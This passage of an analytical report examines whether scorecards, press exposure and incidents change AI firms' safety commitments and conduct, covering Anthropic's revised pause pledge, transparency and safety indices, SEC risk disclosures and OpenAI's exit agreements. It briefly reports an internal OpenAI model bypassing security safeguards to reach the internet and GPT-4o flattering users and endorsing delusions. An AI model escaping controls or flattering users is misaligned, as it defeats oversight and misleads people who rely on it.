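Some remedies are cheap, such as publishing a test report or setting up a channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Holding back a finished model for several months could cost a firm far more, because it would lose revenue and perhaps customers to a competitor. The facial analysis firms did not face this trade-off, since fixing the bias made their products more accurate overall. If AI firms respond to public criticism as the polluters did, they will adopt the cheap safeguards first and may never adopt the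 expensive ones.

The Indonesian evidence is more encouraging in one respect than the game-theoretic models, in which users ignore harm to other people. The campaigns raised wages in Nike's factories even though the people who bought the shoes did not know the workers. Public concern for strangers can evidently discipline a firm, at least when the remedy costs a few dollars a pair.

Those workers were already underpaid when the campaigns began, though, and the facial analysis products were already making errors, so campaigners could show photographs, payslips and error rates. An AI catastrophe has to be prevented before there is anything comparable to show. Critics must therefore name a firm for a risk, and the firm can reply that the risk is small and that its own experts, who have seen more of the evidence, disagree with the critics.

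## How far AI firms have kept their public commitments

It is harder for a firm to dismiss critics who compare its conduct with its own published promises. That comparison takes some work, though, because firms and governments rarely write promises in a form that anyone can check.

### Turning a promise into a score

To check a promise, researchers break it into yes-or-no questions, decide what counts as evidence, and set a rule for adding up the answers. Wang and colleagues did this for the eight White House commitments of 2023. The third commitment, for example, asked firms to protect model weights by keeping them in "an appropriately secure environment", running an insider threat detection programme, and limiting access to people whose jobs require it. The researchers made each of these requirements an indicator.

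A firm scored 1 on an indicator if it had published enough by the end of 2024 to show that it was doing what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Leaks, news stories and outside analyses didn't count. Anthropic got two points because it had described security practices for its model weights and mentioned an insider risk programme. It didn't get a third because it had written about tools for managing access but hadn't specified that they restricted access to weights.

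| Firm | Secure environment | Insider threat programme | Limited access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Amazon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| Google | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| Eleven other firms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The average is 17%, the lowest for any of the eight commitments. The researchers list Palantir among the eleven firms at zero but give it full marks in their detailed score table. Counting those marks would raise the average to 23%.

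The full study covers 16 firms and 30 indicators, for a total of 480 judgements. The average score was 52%. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%. Two researchers made each judgement separately and agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest. Because they initially disagreed so often, a gap of one or two indicators between firms means little.

The totals depend heavily on how many indicators each commitment has. Public reporting has seven and weight security has three, so a firm that published nothing about securing its model weights could still score 90%. The totals also include points awarded by default. Anthropic got all four points for watermarking because it made no audio or image models. Excluding them lowers its score from 80% to 77%.

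A firm can also get a point without doing something well. Wang and colleagues gave Google, Microsoft and Meta a point each for covering AI systems in their bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first commitments, reported that all three firms excluded important safety problems from their bounties, including jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that even a bounty like that arguably complied, because the commitment was so vague.

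### Early signatories and late ones

The seven firms that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap. They suspect that the first group's business practices already matched the commitments more closely.

Inflection's score supports that suspicion. The company signed in July but scored 37%, no better than the weakest of the September signatories. The other six July firms averaged 74%, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes technical guidance on safety. Being a large developer in the forum may matter more than signing early. Some of the later firms mostly don't develop models, so a zero for protecting weights is weak evidence that they broke a promise.

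The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show how much the firms did because they had signed.

### Does silence mean failure?

Only one of the eight commitments required publication, so a firm could lose points without breaking a promise. Wang and colleagues reply that it is fair to judge the firms on what they disclose, because the commitments were public and the firms have spoken in favour of transparency. Since the scores rely on the firms' own publications, each firm can also raise its score by publishing more. On the security of model weights, at least one firm had met every indicator, which suggests that the others could disclose more without helping anyone steal their weights.

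That is a good argument for asking firms to disclose more, but it doesn't show that firms that don't disclose are insecure. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories what they had done about each numbered commitment. Ellen Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, described red-teaming, watermarks and the encryption of customer data, but didn't mention protecting model weights. Anyone relying on that email would have given Amazon a zero for protecting weights, yet Wang and colleagues had found a published description of how Amazon secures them. Google, which got no point for a secure environment, told the Brennan Center in January 2025 that it kept its models on its own infrastructure under its Secure AI Framework. Its reply came after the study's cut-off and was too general to show how good the protection was. The 17% is therefore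 best read as a measure of how little outsiders can verify.

### The Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks

Commitments to publish are much easier to check than commitments on security, since anyone can look for the safety frameworks that firms promised in Seoul in May 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard using evidence up to 3 June 2026, covers seven of the 16 signatories.

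| Signatory | Safety framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | First published in September 2023; ninth version in force since 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | First published in 2023; since updated |
| Google | First published in 2024; since extended to manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company |
| Meta | Published by June 2026, with more detail than before on how it identifies risks |
| xAI | Published by June 2026, but with no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision |
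| Mistral | No full framework by June 2026 |
| Z.ai (signed as Zhipu) | None by June 2026 |

Five of the seven signatories that the index covers had published something. The other two had not kept even this easily checked promise more than two years after making it. The index doesn't cover the remaining nine signatories: Amazon, Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection, Microsoft, Naver, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute.

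Two of the five frameworks came before the Seoul summit, so the summit can't have prompted them all. The institute links the recent updates to approaching legal deadlines in the US and the EU. California, New York and the EU have moved to require large developers to publish such frameworks, so a firm updating its framework in 2026 may be preparing to comply with those requirements.

The frameworks also vary in how much they require. The index's reviewers found that some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits, or a clear rule about who decides. When a framework leaves its limits vague, it is very hard for a firm to break the other main Seoul promise, which is to hold back models that exceed those limits.

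### How Anthropic rewrote its pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The safeguards required depended on a model's abilities. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon, Anthropic had to protect it against misuse and against theft by criminals. The company also said the policy helped satisfy its Seoul commitments.

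Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with two lists: what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The measures on the second list are stricter, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet.

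The company still promises to delay in some circumstances, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out in an appendix:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clearly no rival is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every rival with such a model can show strong safety measures | Delay until it matches them |
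| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Anything else | No promise, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The last row includes a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, the situation that worries many safety researchers most. The first two promises also apply only to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff or whose help has doubled the pace of AI progress.

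Anthropic itself judges when a model has reached that point, and outsiders may disagree. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's August risk report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

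### The reasons for the change

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it argued that its old approach had run into three problems. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had not acted as it had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards needed for later models might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a RAND report that describes the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

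Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while others continue, the least careful firms set the pace of development and the careful one loses influence and the ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This is a reasonable argument against promising to stop forever regardless of what others do. It is a weaker argument against any unconditional pause, since a leading firm might lose little influence by delaying for a few months. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it describes, in which it pauses while careless rivals continue, "has not yet arisen".

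OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have retreated too, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. They found that all four firms had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own as they approached danger thresholds, and that some now made the pledge depend on competitors. The reviewers' advice differs by firm:

- They ask Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding", and find it unclear which body there could halt a release without the executives' agreement.
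- At OpenAI, they want to end the leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.
- They ask Meta for measurable thresholds and a way to audit its framework.

Semafor reported that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators stepped in.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. That is a good reason to be cautious about its grades, but Anthropic's own documents confirm that the company changed its pledge.

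### Empty promises or honest revisions?

Critics have a strong case that Anthropic encouraged people to rely on the old promise. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had said that the policy bound the company to the mast. If this one person's recollection is accurate, employees were telling outsiders to treat the policy as binding while the company remained free to rewrite it.

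The timing of an earlier change also looks bad. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its security standard for ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards, had to stop. Anthropic said the biological threat came mostly from large numbers of people misusing a model, not from a few employees stealing it. That may be right, but the company narrowed the requirement in the same month that it first activated the ASL-3 safeguards.

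The old policy did change what Anthropic built. The company credits it with pushing staff to develop classifiers, filters that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons. Anthropic also announced the February revision openly, explained what had failed, and publishes a log of every change. It would have attracted much less criticism if it had kept the old wording and defined the later safeguards so loosely that it would always comply.

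The new policy also adds obligations. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must explain that reasoning, and if the argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. Stuart Russell, one of the index's reviewers, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's policy is more guarded, but it does allow the company to proceed with a model whose absolute risk is significant.

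Anthropic has met at least one of its new public goals early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, ahead of a January 2027 target. The system had to match everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme at getting past filters on chemical and biological weapons. However, Anthropic calls such goals "not hard commitments", and it chose a target it was moderately confident of reaching.

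Both readings are partly right. The promise had effects while it was easy enough to keep, since Anthropic says it met the ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost. The company rewrote the promise before reaching the levels where keeping it might have meant stopping. Nobody can know whether it would have stopped, and it may have been sincere throughout. But a promise gives the public little protection if the firm can withdraw it before it becomes hard to keep, even if the firm does so honestly.

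### The reaction, and a pause without a pledge

The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had scaled back its safety commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken them and that some concluded no lab's safety promises were worth anything.

On 2 April 2026, five weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic added that it might consider pausing in cases its appendix didn't cover. This wording does not commit the company to anything. Criticism could have prompted the addition, but Anthropic described its changes as mostly clarifications. In July, the Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic to reverse the retreat. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4 as current, so the old pledge has not returned. There is also no sign that OpenAI, Google DeepMind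 or Meta has restored its own pledge.

Firms have changed their conduct more than their promises. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development on 12 September. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes training delays at two firms. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. On 30 November, Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

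The security failure is an obvious alternative explanation for OpenAI's delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident prompted his company's decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing down, and describes Anthropic's own steps as voluntary and unilateral. These steps weaken the claim that a firm can't hold back alone, though acting alone is easier when its main rivals have just endorsed a slower pace.

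Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. This new promise is much smaller than the pledge it dropped in February. Amodei hopes to formalise the company's steps over time. For now, Anthropic could start pre-training again in January without breaking any published commitment, even if its safeguards have not improved.

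## Whether firms change after being graded or after an incident

Wang and colleagues scored each firm once, so their results can't show whether a low score led any firm to improve. Two scorecards, which each grade several firms against a common list of indicators, have now been published often enough to look for improvement. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, grades what AI developers disclose. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades how well they manage risk.

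The graders try to cover the leading developers, so there is no comparison group of similar ungraded firms, equivalent to the untargeted factories in Indonesia. A better grade could therefore reflect a new law, new management or a new way of grading, rather than the effect of being graded.

### A transparency score that rose and then fell

The transparency index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a firm discloses the wages it pays for work on its training data. When the first edition came out in 2023, Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's creators, hoped that showing firms how they compared with competitors would "motivate them to improve their transparency", according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Two more editions have followed, the latest in December 2025.

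| Edition | Firms scored | Average score | Top score | Firms that submitted a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Not requested |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 14 of 19 contacted (74%) |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 7 of 23 contacted (30%) |

For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the researchers kept the same 100 indicators but changed how they gathered evidence. In 2023 they searched for what firms had already published. In 2024 they asked each firm to report on every indicator, and firms could use the report to release new information. Every company that appeared in both editions did so. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) say in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that firms released new information on 16.6 indicators on average, and that this explains much of the rise in scores.

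This is unusually direct evidence that graders changed what firms did, because the firms wrote the reports at the graders' request. Some of the new information was minor, such as companies' clarifications that they did not use human labour to create training data. More usefully, several firms revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models. However, these were all changes in disclosure and don't show that any firm made a model safer.

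The gain also depended on firms continuing to cooperate. Only seven of the 14 firms that filed reports in 2024 did so again, and no new firm joined them. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped. One company that declined said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency didn't suit a firm selling to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy.

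### How much of the fall was real

The 2025 researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Many indicators became stricter. A firm could previously earn a point for a vague account of what its model could do, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. A few became easier. For example, one now covers only the five largest sources of data instead of all of them. The 17-point drop therefore doesn't mean that firms published 17% less.

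Four newcomers also pulled the average down. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each, a total of 86. The 13 firms together scored 529, so the average for the nine that the researchers had graded before was

$$\frac{529 - 86}{9} \approx 49$$

Without the newcomers, the drop from 58 would have been about nine points. This correction is rough because five firms from the 2024 edition also left the index.

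Seven of those nine firms scored lower than in 2024, while IBM and Writer scored much higher. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, and the other four each lost fewer than 10, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Losses that small could easily come from how much effort a firm put into responding, since companies gained almost ten points on average when they replied to their draft scores with corrections and additions.

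Effort can't fully explain the larger losses. Mistral stopped filing reports, but so did Anthropic, which lost only five points. Meta filed one and still lost 29. The clearest evidence of a real decline is information that a firm disclosed in one edition and withheld in the next. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but none of them in 2025, though it still came third overall that year.

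Rankings offer another check, since a harder test should lower every firm's score. Of the six firms in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI came first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025. AI21 Labs rose from 25 points to 66. Some of this reshuffling would happen by chance, because firms with very high or low scores on a noisy measure tend to score closer to the average later. Still, Meta probably did become less open relative to its rivals.

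IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which all sell mainly to other businesses, took the top three places in 2025. The five graded members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, finished in the exact middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. If so, grading could keep a large firm from becoming the least transparent but give it little reason to lead.

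### Letter grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute hopes its index will counteract commercial incentives by "creating reputational pressure". The July 2026 edition covers nine firms and has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Existential safety means preparing for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, including planning how to keep control of them.

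The institute's staff collect evidence from public documents and a 35-question survey, then pass it to seven outside experts. Each expert gives every company a letter grade in the domains they know best and decides how much each indicator matters. The institute converts the letters to numbers (A is 4.0, C is 2.0, F is 0) and averages them for each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

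The first edition, in November 2024, covered six firms. The last two editions are the easiest to compare, because 35 of the 37 indicators stayed the same.

| Firm | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
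| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

Of the eight firms graded in both editions, Meta's grade rose, four firms' grades fell and three stayed the same. No firm scored above D+ in existential safety, although the institute wrote in its key findings only that no company exceeds C-.

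Some of these changes may mean very little. The Future of Life Institute counts a C+ as 2.3 points and appears to round down, so OpenAI missed that grade by 0.02 points, though one passage of the institute's full report gives it a C+. The panel also gained a member between the two editions, and when only a few people grade each domain, one new reviewer can move an average by more than 0.02 points.

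xAI's fall is harder to dismiss. Both of the new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, belong to the current harms domain, where xAI got an F. Its overall score of 0.65 means that its six domain scores add up to 3.9, and a D requires a total of 6. Even a C for current harms would have left it just short of its winter grade. Reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and xAI failed to return the survey for the first time.

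The public mostly sees these grades through the press. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), an AFP story, opened its report on the July results with Anthropic's first place and the industry's failure to deal with existential threats. Coverage like this may reward the leader for being ahead of the others, even when its grade is a C+.

### Changes that matched the criteria

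Firms knew from the winter edition what would earn them marks in the summer, and several made changes that matched those criteria. Meta and Google DeepMind expanded their safety frameworks, and Meta's bug bounties now cover catastrophic risks. Anthropic committed to third-party audits.

All of these changes could plausibly have other causes. Reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to risk changed after it reshuffled its leadership. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires independent audits. Legal deadlines may explain the new safety frameworks, and they could also explain better grades, because the institute's evidence sheets match its indicators to the EU's code of practice and to American state laws. A company can therefore improve its grade just by complying with them, whether or not anyone there cares about the index.

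Firms mostly didn't do what the institute asked when it was burdensome. The four largest American developers in the index weakened their pause pledges. No company tested the flagship models in the index with human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people do harm. Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and developers paid some of the outside testers. This resembles what Chatterji and Toffel found among polluters, which improved after bad ratings mainly where improvement was inexpensive or regulation was heavy.

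In July, the Future of Life Institute asked Google DeepMind to set up an independent audit and Meta to find a way of auditing its framework. Two months later, six firms agreed, in an accord with the president, to hire outside auditors. The timing is consistent with the institute's requests having had an effect, but the president has much more influence over the firms than a scorecard does.

### What firms tell investors after an incident

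Incidents pressure firms differently because the harm has already happened. *Whose Risks Count?*, by Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), examines whether companies then start warning investors about that kind of harm. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be legally liable for misleading statements.

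The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from public databases and sorted them into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security flaws. For 1,901 incidents, the company involved had filed reports both before and after. They checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident, and whether afterward it disclosed the risk in its next regular filing or reported the incident separately.

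| | Disclosed afterwards | Not disclosed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed before the incident | 845 | 7 |
| Not disclosed before the incident | 99 | 950 |

Of the 1,049 incidents in the bottom row, 99 (9%) were followed by disclosure. The rest include one from November 2024, when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, disclosed no risk of that type before or after.

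The 9% may still be too high an estimate of the influence of incidents. Nearly two thirds of the 99 incidents began in 2023 or 2024, when Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were widening the range of AI risks they disclosed, so some of these disclosures would probably have come anyway. The estimate could also be too low, because the researchers looked only as far as the next filing and could have counted a firm that took a year to respond as never responding.

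Over a longer period, disclosure has improved. In 2022, 68% of incidents involved a type of risk that a company disclosed neither before nor after the incident. That share fell to 26% in the first half of 2026. But firms began disclosing many types of risk at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore think a shock that affected all firms is a more likely cause than individual incidents.

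Firms that had already disclosed a risk rarely said much more about it after it materialised. In 88% of the 845 cases where this happened, the firm left the passage unchanged or edited it without adding anything about the risk. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents, about 1%, led a firm to add text about the specific product, technology or harm involved. After a fatal Tesla crash, for example, the company named its Full Self-Driving feature.

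Firms' disclosures also depend heavily on who gets hurt. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. A crash can lead to a lawsuit or a recall, which costs shareholders money, while no particular person can sue because news has become less reliable. The researchers conclude that public authorities could get companies to disclose such harms by fining companies for them.

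Some firms changed their conduct after an incident, though their filings had little to do with these changes. Cruise, a robotaxi company, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in 2023, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute these changes to regulators, courts or the press.

The study's largest gap is that it leaves out private companies. OpenAI appears in more incidents than any SEC-registered firm except Alphabet, but none of its incidents count towards the 9%.

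### Which risks large companies acknowledge

Companies also discuss risks outside their SEC filings. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched annual reports, AI principles and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any mention of the same 24 types of risk. The sample included the top 100 companies by market value and 100 chosen at random from the next 900.

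An estimated 62% of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledge no AI risks at all, plus or minus about eight percentage points. Among the top 100, the figure is 32%.

The 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100 acknowledged the most risks, eight on average, but rarely the ones most relevant to catastrophe. Eleven mentioned discrimination, but only two mentioned misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human goals or values. None of the top 100 companies mentioned developers racing one another at the expense of safety, which experts in an earlier survey had rated among the most severe risks. Across all 24 risks, there was no clear relationship between how severe experts expected a risk to be and how often companies acknowledged it.

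As with the scores for the White House commitments, a lack of disclosure here doesn't prove neglect. The study also describes a single moment, so it can't show whether firms are becoming more open. It includes one small test of how they respond to outsiders. The researchers successfully emailed 173 of the companies, inviting them to correct errors or add missing documents, and 16 replied.

Compulsory disclosure has a better record in other industries. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers once they had to report them. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a similar result for American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. In both cases, firms had to publish figures that outsiders could compare from year to year, which isn't possible with a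 general warning that AI may produce harmful content.

### Objections to the scorecards

Firms that dislike their grades can point to the Future of Life Institute's campaigning, and some of its reviewers are campaigners too. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a youth group that advocates AI regulation, and David Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with a policy.

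The institute publishes its evidence, so a firm that objects to its grade can dispute particular facts. If the panel were equally harsh on every firm, all the grades would be lower but their order wouldn't change, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the letter grades. But the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the campaigners graded differently from the academics.

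Graders may also have ties to the firms. Kevin Klyman, a lead author of the 2025 transparency index, took a job at Google that October. Wan and colleagues state that all scores were final by then, that Klyman had no further role, and that Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's contributions.

Changing the indicators gives firms another reason to dismiss a bad score. Wan and colleagues say they changed them because the old ones rewarded useless disclosures, such as saying that a language model is capable of "text generation", and had fallen behind the technology. That justifies the new list, but they could have scored the returning firms on both lists for one year to show how much of the fall in scores came from the firms rather than the new list. The safety index changes its indicators less, but its reviewers can weigh them differently each time, so its standards may shift without any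 visible change.

A more serious objection is that scorecards reward paperwork. The Future of Life Institute admits that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful and that it can't assess how well they protect their model weights. A firm with a talented policy team could earn a good grade for a framework that its engineers ignore. The index's grades for current harms rest partly on tests of the models themselves, and they rank some firms differently. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai got an F for risk assessment while Meta got a D+, but both got a C- for current harms, where Meta got a D-. That domain also counts incidents and military work, so the tests may not explain the whole difference.

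Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a scorecard on 1 December that relies entirely on testing. It measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks to get around the refusals. A company can't improve its score by publishing a better policy, but the scorecard doesn't measure whether the company would delay a dangerous release.

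A firm that discloses more gives its graders more to criticise. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its external testing related to its internal use of a model, and it revealed that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then told OpenAI to evaluate the risks earlier. Its rivals may do the same or worse, but none of them received that recommendation because they did not disclose their practice.

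Overall, though, openness still seems to help a firm's grade. The five companies that returned the safety index's survey took the top five places, and firms that wrote their own reports for the transparency index scored considerably higher than those that didn't. Careful firms may be more willing to answer questions, so this doesn't prove that answering raised their grades. A grader could preserve the incentive to answer by scoring an unanswered question no higher than a bad answer.

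## Cases of press exposure and customer backlash

Scorecards come out months apart, so many things besides the scorecard could explain a change in a firm's grade. News stories and firms' responses to them have dates, so a single case can sometimes show cause and effect more clearly than a series of grades, but it can't show how often exposure works. Several cases since 2024 are documented well enough to apply the five checks. These cases involve OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, a start-up whose users talk to artificial characters.

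### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign very restrictive exit documents, including a lifelong non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would have broken it, according to the Vox text quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. People who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. That equity could be worth millions of dollars, and threatening to take it away was fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley, according to the opening of Vox's second story in AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024).

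Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision and that this was "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed running openai". Vox then published company documents that made it harder to believe the leadership hadn't known. The blogger Hasnain quotes the passage about a termination letter that required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days to keep their equity. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed that letter.

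On Thursday 23 May, six days after the first story, OpenAI wrote to tell former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It also released most of them from the non-disparagement clause and promised to remove the clause from future exit papers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The release did not cover agreements in which the promise not to criticise was mutual.

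The provision had been in place since 2019, and OpenAI freed its former employees from it only after Vox had written about them. The best rival explanation comes from Kwon, who told staff that "The team did catch this ~month ago", so the company might have fixed its paperwork without any press coverage. But correcting future contracts would not have required a letter to people who had already left.

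Legal pressure doesn't explain when OpenAI removed the clauses either. In July 2024 The Washington Post revealed that whistleblowers had filed a complaint about OpenAI's employee agreements, and senators then asked the company to commit to not enforcing the clauses. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had already removed them, in comments reported by Whistleblower Network News.

Employees probably mattered more than the general public here. Bloomberg reported that they raised concerns after the Vox story, and some disliked having their shares tied to a promise of silence. An AI company can't easily replace its researchers, so it has good reason to worry about a story that makes them distrust their contracts.

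The change seems to have lasted. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 twelve former employees asked a court to let them support part of Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, and that their brief accused the company of betraying its mission. Some of them may never have signed the clause, but open criticism on that scale would have been much riskier under the old terms. OpenAI (2026) published a policy in January that bans retaliation against staff who raise concerns and accepts their right to report to government agencies. The policy also mentions an anonymous hotline, but that opened in April 2024, before the Vox story, so it can't have been a response to it.

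Confidentiality agreements still prevent current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. A former researcher can therefore say that OpenAI is careless but may be unable to publish the evidence. The reversal changed an internal practice, the third rung on the ladder of outcomes, though it did not by itself make any model safer. It may come close to the fourth rung, since former employees could presumably rely on OpenAI's written release if the company sued them.

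### A chatbot that flattered its users

OpenAI responded even faster to a backlash in April 2025. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and the chatbot became sycophantic, praising almost any idea. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the chatbot also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. VentureBeat (2025) reported that users, AI experts and former executives complained publicly, some about the model endorsing delusions. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

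A commercial motive could also explain the rollback, because people may stop using a chatbot that annoys them. But according to a forum summary, *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, the model had done well in offline evaluations and limited user trials, and the company gave too little weight to expert testers who thought it "felt slightly off". OpenAI therefore probably learned something from public complaints that it had failed to learn from its tests. Many of the critics were also customers, so public scrutiny and the commercial motive worked together in this case.

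OpenAI could reverse the change easily because it still had the old version, but preventing the next failure is harder. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when learning from their feedback. The company also promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch and to add an early testing phase. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem was industry-wide and that fully solving it would require deeper changes to how companies train models.

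Outsiders could confirm the rollback by opening the app, but they can't easily tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise about blocking launches. The company halted a rollout over safety concerns in September 2026, which is consistent with the promise, but nothing links the decision to it.

### Meta's rules on romance with children

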